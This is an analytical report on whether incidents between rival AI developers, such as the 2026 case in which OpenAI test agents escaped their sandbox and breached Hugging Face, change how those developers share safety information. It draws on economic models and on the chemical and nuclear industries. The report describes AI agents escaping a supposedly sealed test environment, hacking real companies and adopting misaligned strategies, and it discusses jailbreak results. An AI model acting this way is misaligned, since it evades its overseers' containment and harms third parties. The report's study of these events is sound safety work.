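# How incidents between rival AI developers affect safety cooperation and information sharing

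## What is an incident between rival developers, and what does safety cooperation consist of?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for the AI industry. The agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were taking a hacking test when they escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified the attackers as its own models.

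The two companies went on to investigate together, though a company in Hugging Face's position could have sued and one in OpenAI's could have kept quiet. Do incidents like this one lead competing AI developers to tell each other more or less about the safety of their systems, and why?

In this report, a developer is a company that builds AI models, and a frontier developer is one of the few that build the most capable ones. A cross-company incident is an event in which one company's system, staff or conduct harms another company, or in which a single failure affects several rivals at once. This definition covers very different events. A company whose rival copied its product has different reasons to talk, or to stop talking, than a company whose rival lost control of a test.

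### Four kinds of incident

The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident in which one developer's system harmed another company. Nobody at OpenAI chose the target, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent.

A developer can also deliberately copy a rival's model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three other developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. This is usually called adversarial distillation. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit through which six large developers share safety and security information, treats it as a safety matter in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) because the copy may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards.

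One failure can affect several rivals when they share a supplier. Irregular, a security company that tests how well models can hack, ran a test environment with live internet access, although OpenAI and Anthropic had told their models there was none. Irregular had also given a fictional target company a name that turned out to match a real web domain. As a result, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked real systems. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) counts four separate announcements of what Irregular regards as one issue.

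The remaining kind of incident is a commercial or legal dispute, which need not involve a safety failure. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had poached employees and encouraged them to steal source code. A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again on 15 June, the second time without allowing xAI to amend its complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

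The categories overlap. For the companies that the models attacked, the Irregular case was harm by a developer's system, while for the four developers it was a supplier's mistake that exposed them all. Sorting incidents is still worthwhile because different parties hold the useful knowledge in each category. After an accidental break-in, each side holds part of the evidence. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 attack events but could not name the attacker, and OpenAI had the records of its own models. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that their first accounts differed on how the break-in happened. OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset that abused its data processing.

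Victims of distillation need to share information with each other because each sees only the accounts on its own platform. Anthropic traced some of the campaigns partly with help from industry partners who had observed the same actors. In the Irregular case, the supplier was the one that could see that several customers had the same problem. A trade-secrets suit may contain nothing that anyone needs to make a model safer, but it can still damage relations between the people who would share safety information.

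Hugging Face is only partly a rival of OpenAI. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* counts it among the leading open-source AI companies, but also describes it as a platform where other developers build and share their models. Those open models are a substitute for OpenAI's paid ones. During the incident, for example, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, ran into their safety filters, and switched to an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on its own machines. But Hugging Face is not competing to build the most capable model. OpenAI gives up less of its competitive advantage by helping it than by helping Anthropic or Google, so good relations between the two are a fairly easy test of whether rivals cooperate.

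Most of the other organisations that AI systems broke into in 2026 do not appear to have been AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names none of its three victims. One was a security company whose malware scanner happened to install a malicious software package that Claude had uploaded to a public registry. Meta's model got into a third-party service, and OpenAI found that its models had used four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face break-in. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports no evidence of a breach at any of the supplier's customers, which are the developers themselves. It also explains that several customers' models targeted the same real domain, so adding up the developers' announcements would count some victims more than once.

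The 2026 record is mostly about rivals that had each harmed an outsider, often in the same way, and could learn from one another's mistakes. It includes no cases in which one frontier developer's model damaged another frontier developer.

### Five forms of cooperation

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief the Frontier Model Forum published two months before the Hugging Face break-in, distinguishes the three activities in its title by timing, direction, purpose and the people involved. People in the industry often use the three terms interchangeably. The brief does not cover two other forms of safety cooperation, cross-developer evaluation and joint standards.

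Suppose engineers at one developer find a trick that makes their model drop its safeguards, and suspect that it works on other companies' models too. If they warn their counterparts before anyone exploits it, that is information sharing. It is continuous, with no event needed to trigger it, and each participant both gives and receives information. The Forum's definition also covers exchange with researchers, governments and civil society, but exchange between companies is the part that matters for rivals. It is usually voluntary and confidential. Under the agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025, a company may use what it learns only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its safeguards or its tests. The Forum acknowledges that this sharing is fragile, because companies hold back once they fear that a regulator, a competitor or a court will use the information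 against them.

In incident reporting, a company notifies a designated government body that an event has met a set threshold, within a set time and often because a law requires it. Rivals learn of the event only if that body passes the lesson on, and how secret the report stays depends on the law behind it. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, fall below the threshold. An example might be a model that reached the open internet during a test and stopped before touching anything. The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary sharing, arguing that very broad reporting duties make serious cases harder to spot and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. That argument has some merit, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, and they have an interest in a narrow duty.

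Incident response means containing an event, telling those affected and repairing the damage. It happens under time pressure, and each party learns what it needs for its own repairs. After the July break-in, OpenAI told the maker of Artifactory, a program for storing software packages, about the flaw OpenAI's models had exploited. It also began notifying the owners of the other services the models had used, contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, and hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. The Forum expects the affected developer's technical, legal and security staff to lead such work. In July, staff from two companies were involved, and Hugging Face's had already stopped the intrusion and begun reconstructing it when OpenAI's made contact.

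In a cross-developer evaluation, one developer tests a rival's model for safety, with the rival's consent. The testers learn how a competitor's model behaves under pressure, and the owner gets criticism from people who know where such models tend to go wrong. The two companies agree on when the test takes place, how much access the testers get and what either side may publish. Testing by an outside specialist such as Irregular differs because the specialist does not sell a competing model, although it learns things about several rivals that they do not know about each other. Irregular delayed its public account until all the customers concerned had commented, out of respect for their separate processes.

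Joint standards are methods that several companies agree to follow, such as how to seal off a test environment. They usually take the longest to develop. They are also the least confidential form of cooperation, because a standard can reflect what was learned from a failure without naming the company that failed. The 2026 incidents created an obvious demand for a joint standard. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, suggested in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that existing best practice might no longer be enough. Irregular, a supplier, has promised a white paper on running hacking tests securely, which would become a joint standard only if the developers adopted it. Irregular also wants organisations to agree in advance on how to exchange sensitive evidence such as model transcripts.

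Rival developers also learned a good deal from each other's publications in 2026, although publication is not one of these forms of cooperation and needs no confidential channel. After OpenAI's statement of 21 July, Anthropic began searching its own test records and went through 141,006 runs. When it published its findings, it urged other developers to do the same.

### Telling stronger cooperation from weaker

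The amount of useful information that companies exchange is the most direct measure of cooperation, but also the hardest for outsiders to see. The Forum calls the first year of its sharing agreement "promising" and reports concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it does not say how many items were shared or faults fixed. Even a count of items shared could overstate cooperation if many were warnings that nobody could use, a kind of over-sharing the Forum warns against.

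Speed is easier to measure, as long as one separates the time until the victims hear from the time until other developers with the same weakness hear. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on 23 July, notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and published on 30 July. Google learned at the end of July that its Gemini model had broken into other companies' systems, and did not confirm it publicly until September. Public dates can overstate how long information took to reach other developers. Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July, so all four may have known privately long before the last of them commented publicly.

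Candour means sharing the details that others could use, including the embarrassing ones. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published an in-depth report on the break-in, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's 37-page technical report followed on 26 August. On the same day, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Google had felt that its own case did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). A developer may give a short account in good faith, since investigators may not yet know the answer and some details would help attackers. Whether it later fills the gaps,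 and whether it gives rivals the missing details in private, are better evidence of its candour.

Membership matters because a company can share information freely within a small group and share nothing outside it. The Forum piloted its exchange among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot did not include Hugging Face, xAI or the three developers that Anthropic accused of distillation. Cooperation would be growing if companies involved in an incident joined, and shrinking if members left or shared their best information with only a few trusted partners.

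Two companies that investigate a break-in together have to deal with each other, since each needs the other's evidence. Their relationship has become stronger if they are still exchanging findings a year later, when no emergency forces them to and one may be suing the other.

Improving one of these measures can worsen another. Members may share less openly in a larger group, and a report written quickly may contain little detail. The Forum cautions that deadlines which assume a finished analysis tend to produce unreliable reports. An increase in one measure after an incident does not show that cooperation improved if it caused another to fall.

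Announcements are weak evidence of cooperation because they are easy to make, and both sides have reasons to sound friendly after an incident. OpenAI put the word "partner" in the title of its first statement about the break-in and ended the statement with a grateful quotation from Delangue. Meta, after confirming that its own model had misbehaved in a test, told Fortune (2026) that it would issue a full retrospective, but that promise is evidence of candour only once the retrospective is published. The absence of an announcement is also hard to interpret, because the most valuable exchanges are often confidential. The Forum's members signed their agreement sixteen months before the Hugging Face break-in, so an exchange that took place after the break-in may not have resulted from it.

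Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of cooperation. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives selected defenders its models without the usual restrictive filters. This is real help, although Hugging Face is only a partial rival. Anthropic went further with METR by signing an agreement for an investigation of Anthropic's incidents that allows its employees to share confidential information with the investigators. But METR does not compete with Anthropic, and the same terms between two frontier developers would be much stronger evidence.

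## Why would an incident make rivals share more, or less?

A company that warns a rival about a safety flaw spends staff time, takes on legal risk and may lose an advantage, while the rival gets most of the benefit. Economists studied this problem in the early 2000s, after the US government had begun urging companies to tell each other about hacking attempts through industry bodies called information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). They wrote about computer security, but a flaw in an AI model raises the same problem.

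### Free-riding and lost advantage

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two companies that each have one set of data to protect. A company's chance of a breach falls as it spends more on security. It also falls when the other company spends more and shares what it learns, because a discovery can protect both. Each company tries to minimise its expected cost, which is its security spending plus the chance of a breach multiplied by the loss it would cause.

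Both companies would gain if someone could force them to share information. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the first company would spend 10 on security without sharing and the second would spend 8. If the first shares a quarter of what it learns and the second shares half, they can cut their spending to about 7 and 6.3 and stay as secure as before. In other versions of the model, security rises or falls slightly, but total cost always goes down.

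Suppose each company decides for itself how much to share, and the first company in the example stops sharing. The second must go back to spending 8 to stay as secure as it was. It still shares half of what it learns, so the first company now receives more than before and can cut its own spending to 6. The second company gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to keep sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that, without some further incentive, the only stable outcome is that neither company shares anything, although both would be better off if both did.

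Economists call this free-riding, and it occurs in the model even though the companies aren't competing, so neither wins customers when the other suffers a breach. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out such gains, noting that a company that profits from a rival's breach already has a reason not to help prevent it. They had little data to compare with the theory, but what they had was consistent with it. In a 2002 survey, about 48 percent of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said it notified an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC).

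They also proposed a remedy in which the sharing body would charge each member for the other members' actual losses and pay it a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully. A company that has to pay for its rival's breaches will want to prevent them. Such a levy would be hard to run, because the body would need to know each member's potential losses and how that member's spending affected its risk.

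Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added competition to the model and got a more hopeful answer. In their version, two companies that sell similar products choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set prices. Sharing is risky because news of a company's weaknesses may leak and drive customers away. They cite NGSS, a software security company that broke off relations in January 2003 with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems. NGSS complained that CERT had passed on the vulnerabilities NGSS had reported, and that potential competitors had received them.

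Gal-Or and Ghose weigh that risk against a benefit that the earlier model lacked. Customers who know that suppliers work together on security trust all of them more, so demand rises for both companies. If this effect is large enough, the companies still share some information even when each seeks only its own profit.

Surprisingly, companies whose products are closer substitutes share more. Such companies tend to undercut each other's prices. When one of them shares security information, demand for its rival's product rises and the rival can charge more, which lets the first company keep its own price up too. Sharing therefore reduces price competition, and it helps most where that competition would be strongest. Larger companies also share more, because they benefit from any improvement across more sales.

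The two papers differ mainly over how customers behave. If customers do not reward a company for its rival's openness, or if they leave it because the rival now looks safer, the extra demand disappears and Gal-Or and Ghose also find that nobody shares. Companies have less incentive to share, too, when the information lowers a rival's cost of serving each customer, since the rival can then cut its prices. An AI developer might well worry about this with a safety technique that also makes a model cheaper to run. Neither paper tests its model on real exchanges, and both call for studies of what members of sharing bodies tell each other.

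### When a rival's failure hurts, and when it helps

Whether a company gains or loses from a rival's failure depends on two opposing effects. In a contagion effect, one company's failure discredits the whole industry, so its rivals lose money too. In a competitive effect, customers leave the company that failed for its rivals. Contagion works much like the levy that Gordon and colleagues designed, because it makes a company pay for other companies' failures.

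Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, measured which effect was larger when a company went bankrupt. On average, its competitors' shares fell 1 percent. They fell more in industries with a lot of debt, and in those where the share prices of the bankrupt company and its competitors usually moved together. In highly concentrated industries with little debt, competitors' shares rose.

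Share prices that move together suggest similar businesses, so bad news about one company probably applies to the rest. A company with heavy debt will struggle to survive a fall in sales or to expand when a competitor fails. Where only a few companies serve a market, the customers of a failed one have few alternatives, so each survivor can expect to gain a good share of them.

Later research fits this pattern. Cheng and McDonald, in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, found that surviving airlines' shares rose when another airline went bankrupt, while surviving railroads' shares fell when another railroad did. They attributed the difference to the structure of the two markets. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* reports that lenders also charge companies more for loans made around the time of a rival's bankruptcy, though the increase is smaller in concentrated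 industries.

A bankruptcy is only roughly comparable to a safety failure, which can bring in regulators and frighten the public. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, compare the reputation that companies in an industry share to a shared fishery. People who cannot tell good companies from bad ones punish them all. The US government, for example, could not establish which companies had filled certain toxic waste dumps, so it charged every chemical producer a fee for the clean-up. Barnett and King also cite research on car recalls in which General Motors' shares lost more after a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company's own shares did. The same research found that a drug recall hurt competing drug companies.

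An incident at one frontier AI developer could help its rivals or hurt them. There are few developers, and many customers can switch models, so a developer might profit from a rival's trouble. But the developers build similar systems in similar ways, and most outsiders cannot judge whose are safer, so an incident at one might damage trust in all of them. The kind of incident probably matters as much as the structure of the industry. If a developer loses its customers' data, those customers may simply move to a rival, whereas a model that hacks third parties gives legislators a reason to restrict every developer.

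### A worked example

The following example is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A company has found a flaw in its AI model and fixed it. There is a probability q that its rival's model has the same flaw, and a probability p that the flaw, if untreated, causes an incident. An incident at the rival would cost the company an amount C through contagion and gain it an amount G in new customers. Warning the rival costs S in legal and commercial exposure. If a warning always prevents the incident, the company profits from giving one when

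S < q × p × (C − G).

The right-hand side is the harm the company can expect to avoid. Subtracting S gives the net gain from sharing. Each row in the table keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Situation | q | p | C | G | S | Net gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 4 | −5 |
| A public scandal makes contagion worse | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 4 | +3 |
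| A lawsuit makes sharing riskier | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 12 | −5 |
| A shared supplier has given both the flaw | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 12 | +2 |

Initially, the company would not warn its rival even if doing so had no downside, because it expects to gain more customers from the rival's incident than it would lose through contagion. After the scandal, it would accept exposure of up to 7 to prevent another incident, so it would again not warn its rival once a lawsuit raises the exposure to 12. When the company learns that both models got the flaw from the same supplier, it would accept up to 14.

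One incident can do all of this. A break-in that makes the news raises C, a lawsuit over the damage raises S, and investigators may trace the cause to a supplier that several companies use, as happened with a testing company in 2026. To tell whether rivals will share more after an incident, we would therefore need to know how much it changed each of these quantities, not only how serious it was.

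A flaw that both companies have encourages sharing only when contagion from the rival's failure would hurt the company more than that failure would benefit it. If q rises to 1 and the other starting values stay the same, the net gain from sharing falls from −5 to −6, because the rival is more likely to fail and the company would profit from that.

The calculation also includes only the company's own gains and losses, so a company that followed it strictly could stay silent when a warning would do a great deal of good for people the rival's model might hurt. Managers who care about those people will share more than the calculation predicts.

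It also treats the warning as a single event, although a small group of developers will keep finding flaws for years. Suppose two companies are both at the starting point, where a company loses 5 by giving a warning, and that it gains 6 by receiving one. If each gives and receives one warning every round, each gains 1 per round. A company that stays quiet this time saves 5, but if its rival then stops sharing, it loses that gain of 1 in every later round. If there is always a 90 percent chance of another round, it can expect nine more, so it loses more by staying quiet than it saves. At 80 percent it can expect only four more, so staying quiet leaves it better off.

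An incident can end an exchange of warnings by convincing the companies that they will not be dealing with each other much longer, even if the warnings are as useful as before. Reciprocity also requires each company to notice when the other withholds something. Usually it cannot, because it does not know the warning existed. An investigation may reveal that a company withheld a warning. This could damage trust, or it could lead companies that expect to be found out to share more beforehand.

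Gal-Or and Ghose find a form of reciprocity even without repeated rounds. In their main model, when one company shares more, its rival's most profitable response is to share more as well. If one company commits first, both share more than if they had decided at the same time. This suggests that a developer that shares first after an incident could lead its rival to share more. But a company that cuts back also gives its rival a reason to do the same. The result can reverse if shared information greatly lowers the rival's cost of each sale.

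### Chemicals after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The leak also hurt American chemical companies that had no connection to Union Carbide. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to figures from the industry's trade association cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

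To measure how an accident at one chemical company affects others, Barnett and King followed the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents. The accidents happened at American chemical plants and refineries from 1980 to 2000, and each injured or killed someone. Barnett and King left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share value. After Bhopal, the loss rose to about 1.1 percent. That was almost as much as the company that had the accident lost on average over the whole period, about 1.4 percent.

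In the worked example's terms, C had more than tripled, and the industry did organise. In October 1989 the trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Members opened their plants to visitors, held workshops on good practice and helped each other in emergencies.

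Barnett and King found that from 1990 on, the effect of an average accident on other companies' shares fell to a negligible level. They tested whether memories of Bhopal had merely faded, but the time since the disaster did not explain the change. The improvement came from member companies, whose accidents now did less harm to the rest of the industry. Barnett and King think members had reassured the public by releasing more information about themselves. Their analysis explains only 1 to 2 percent of the movement in share prices, as expected when so much other news affects them, but the pattern held up under several methods.

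Members of the programme paid for the plant tours and the advertising, but when a member had an accident, the programme protected non-members' shares just as well as members'. Non-members were free-riding again, this time on reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, says such programmes have difficulties because a failure of self-regulation often hurts the whole industry, not just the company responsible.

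Investors could become calmer without the plants becoming safer. King and Lenox examined what the companies did, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size making similar products.

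Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known companies, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Members did not clean up faster than non-members, and by the main method they did so more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so it is safer to conclude that the programme brought no measurable improvement in its members' emissions. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the decade. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about 2 among members.

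Part of this result could be due to members reporting their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The codes also covered more than emissions, and later research on plant accidents is more favourable to the programme. Still, the result suggests that meetings and shared advice may not be enough. The poorest performers had the most to learn from the workshops, but on emissions, at least, membership did not help them catch up.

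King and Lenox blame the absence of penalties. The codes required companies to have procedures but let them set their own targets. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. The association could expel members but had never done so for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A company could therefore join for the reputation without changing how it operated.

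Together with the share-price results, this suggests that the programme weakened the companies' reason to watch over each other. Contagion had driven them to cooperate, and the programme reduced it without, as far as the emissions data show, changing how its members behaved. An industry can respond to an incident by making its members safer or by making the next incident less damaging to other companies, and the second may well be cheaper.

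The criticism had an effect. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported on the research, the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In a near miss on 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, and let cooling water escape from the reactor system. The operators cut back the emergency cooling because a misleading instrument reading made them think there was too much water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes, before any serious damage.

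Babcock & Wilcox had built the reactor and sold similar ones to other electricity companies. Within months one of its engineers, Bert Dunn, warned colleagues that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake and needed new instructions. The company had not sent its customers the warning or new instructions by 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

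The sharing models do not explain this failure very well. Electricity companies hardly competed with each other, so G was low, and plants with the same design were very likely to have the same weakness, so q was high. But nobody had the job of getting the lesson from one plant to the next, and the supplier knew about a danger that its customers did not. The formula in the worked example assumes that a company understands what it has found, knows who else is exposed and has somebody to tell.

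The accident raised C for the whole industry. Electricity companies' share prices fell, and nearly thirty years later, when Barnett and King were writing, regulators had still not approved a new American nuclear plant. Before the end of 1979 the companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman later said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", and Joseph Rees took the title of the main study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), from that remark.

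INPO collected reports of events at individual plants, worked out what they meant for other plants and sent them the lessons, which had not happened after Davis-Besse. It also sent teams that included staff from other operators to inspect plants. Rees describes closed meetings where the industry's chief executives saw each plant's score, so an executive with a bad plant had to sit among the people whose businesses it endangered.

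The chemical companies had peer pressure too. Their association held thousands of meetings and considered embarrassment in front of peers its most effective tool. But while the nuclear executives saw inspection results, the chemical executives compared reports that each company had written about itself, which made it hard to shame a company.

INPO could also turn to a government regulator. King and Lenox report that it twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. The commission then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked losing its plant's entire output. The chemical association had no similar threat to make, partly because competition law often limits the penalties companies in one industry can impose on each other.

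Sanctions and peer pressure each made the other more useful. Colleagues could usually settle a problem among themselves because everyone knew that sanctions might follow if they didn't. The institute rarely went to the regulator, so operators could expect most of what they told it to stay private. That privacy matters for information sharing because operators would soon stop disclosing weaknesses to a body that reported every one.

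Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence is weaker than the chemical data in one respect, because he studied a single industry with no large group of non-members for comparison. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which may explain some of the improvement. King still draws a similar lesson from self-regulation more generally. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and need a clear and impartial check on whether members comply.

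King and Lenox add that INPO had the advantage of dealing with fewer companies than the chemical association did, and that government regulation had already reduced competition among them. Frontier AI developers are fewer still, but they compete hard for the same customers. An electricity company had little chance of winning business from a neighbour whose reactor failed, whereas an AI developer can hope to win a rival's customers within days of an incident. An institute for AI developers would therefore probably need stronger sanctions than INPO's to get the same candour.

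## What do rival developers already share through the Frontier Model Forum?

Frontier AI developers set up a private channel for safety information before any serious incident prompted them to. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 with a mandate to create secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to announcements in the Forum's *Publications*, and in March 2025 all six companies signed an agreement on what they would share.

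The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement came twenty months after the Forum was founded. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with members' experts and lawyers on what rivals could tell each other and what legal protection they would need. In the meantime, the Forum took the easier step of briefing other members on several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards) that Anthropic had published, and on OpenAI's published reports of people misusing its models. It also alerted the researchers who could use this material. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little, since they had already decided to publish it.

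American electricity companies set up their institute only after a partial meltdown. The AI developers reached their agreement without a disaster, but they agreed to much less. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum's descriptions of it mention no inspections or penalties.

### What the agreement covers

Members may share three kinds of information. The first is vulnerabilities, which are flaws that make a model unsafe, insecure or unable to work as intended. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data. The second is threats, such as the identity of a group trying to break into or manipulate models, or the technical traces it leaves. The third is what the Forum calls capabilities of concern, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, a developer might find that its new model gives real help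 with a biological weapon or can carry out a cyberattack by itself.

The Frontier Model Forum's nine permitted uses allow a member to use a rival's jailbreaks to test its own model or to generate training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to make its model more competitive. This rule must be hard to enforce, because an engineer who has read how a rival measured its model's hacking ability can't forget it when later asked to make a model better at programming.

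The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. Members are evidently still unsure what the law allows. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to Congress as the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026) asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control rules. He also asked when information that a company volunteers to a government agency might become public.

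The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at the US standards agency in May 2026 that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". This probably makes members more willing to talk, but it also means that government authorities don't learn about incidents from the Forum's channel.

### What members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 gives the fullest public account of the exchanges. It reports that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Jailbreak collections are useful to a rival because it can try each jailbreak on its own model within minutes. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that might come from either a researcher or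 an attacker.

The update gives no counts and doesn't say which companies supplied the material. One company could have contributed nearly everything while five others only received it, the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues' model predicts. Outsiders can confirm that the agreement exists, who signed it and what the Forum has published. For everything else they depend on the Forum's own account, and the Forum has its members' support and a strong incentive to describe its first year favorably.

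The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, ran into the same problem in November 2025. It credited the members with signing the agreement but called the details of its implementation and use "unclear". The February update partly addressed that criticism by naming the kinds of material shared.

Another test of the channel is whether members' defences have become more alike. In July 2026 the testing organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300.

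xAI is outside the Forum, but Google is a founder and had been party to the agreement for sixteen months. FAR.AI also drew up a minimum standard entirely from defences that at least one developer already used in its products, so the weaker models did not have to wait for an invention. The test can't show what Google had learned through the Forum, or how Gemini would have done without it. Google may have known about better defences and decided that they cost too much or blocked too many harmless requests. In either case the exchange had not brought its members to a common level, much as Responsible Care's workshops had not helped the dirtiest chemical companies catch up.

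### Whether a runaway model is within scope

Judging by the Forum's published summaries of the information-sharing agreement, OpenAI could have used the channel in July 2026 to tell other members some of what happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

The threats category fits badly because it covers attacks on AI models, and here the models were the attackers. The vulnerabilities category fits better. OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security matter, but its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later concluded that the company's models had turned to misaligned strategies, methods their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. That tendency is a flaw in a model's intended functioning. But the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve somebody tampering with a model or trying to get past its safeguards, and nobody was doing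 that to OpenAI's models.

The intrusion most clearly fits the Forum's category of capabilities of concern, which includes both offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. This is also the category in which OpenAI had the most to lose commercially. OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. From a frank account of what that model could do, competitors would have learned how far OpenAI's unreleased work had advanced.

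The agreement covers risks unique to frontier AI, but the test environment failed to contain the models because of ordinary computing faults, such as a flaw in a program for storing software packages or a testing supplier's mistaken internet connection. Other developers urgently needed to know about these faults because they were running similar tests, some of them with the same supplier. Read generously, the agreement could cover the faults as part of an account of a dangerous capability. It therefore probably allowed OpenAI to share most of what mattered, without obliging the company to share anything.

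### Who is outside

Hugging Face, the company under attack, was not a member of the Forum, so a warning sent through the Forum would not have reached it. The warning would not have reached xAI either. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares information about incidents or model failures with other companies.

Chinese developers are also outside the Forum. The Institute notes that Chinese rules require them to deal with unlawful AI-generated content and report it to the authorities. These reports go to a regulator rather than to competitors, and they mostly concern illegal content, not models that escape from tests.

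The Forum said in February 2026 that it would pilot information sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", which could include xAI. Smaller laboratories and platforms that host other people's models, such as Hugging Face, would presumably come later, although a jailbreak that works on a large developer's model may well work on the models they build or host.

Independent researchers, who find many of the flaws, have to approach each developer separately. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, reports that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the developers before release, yet even Gleave has found that they dispute how serious a flaw is and promise no action. A researcher who reports a flaw to one Forum member has no assurance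 that the others will hear of it.

### The distillation exchange

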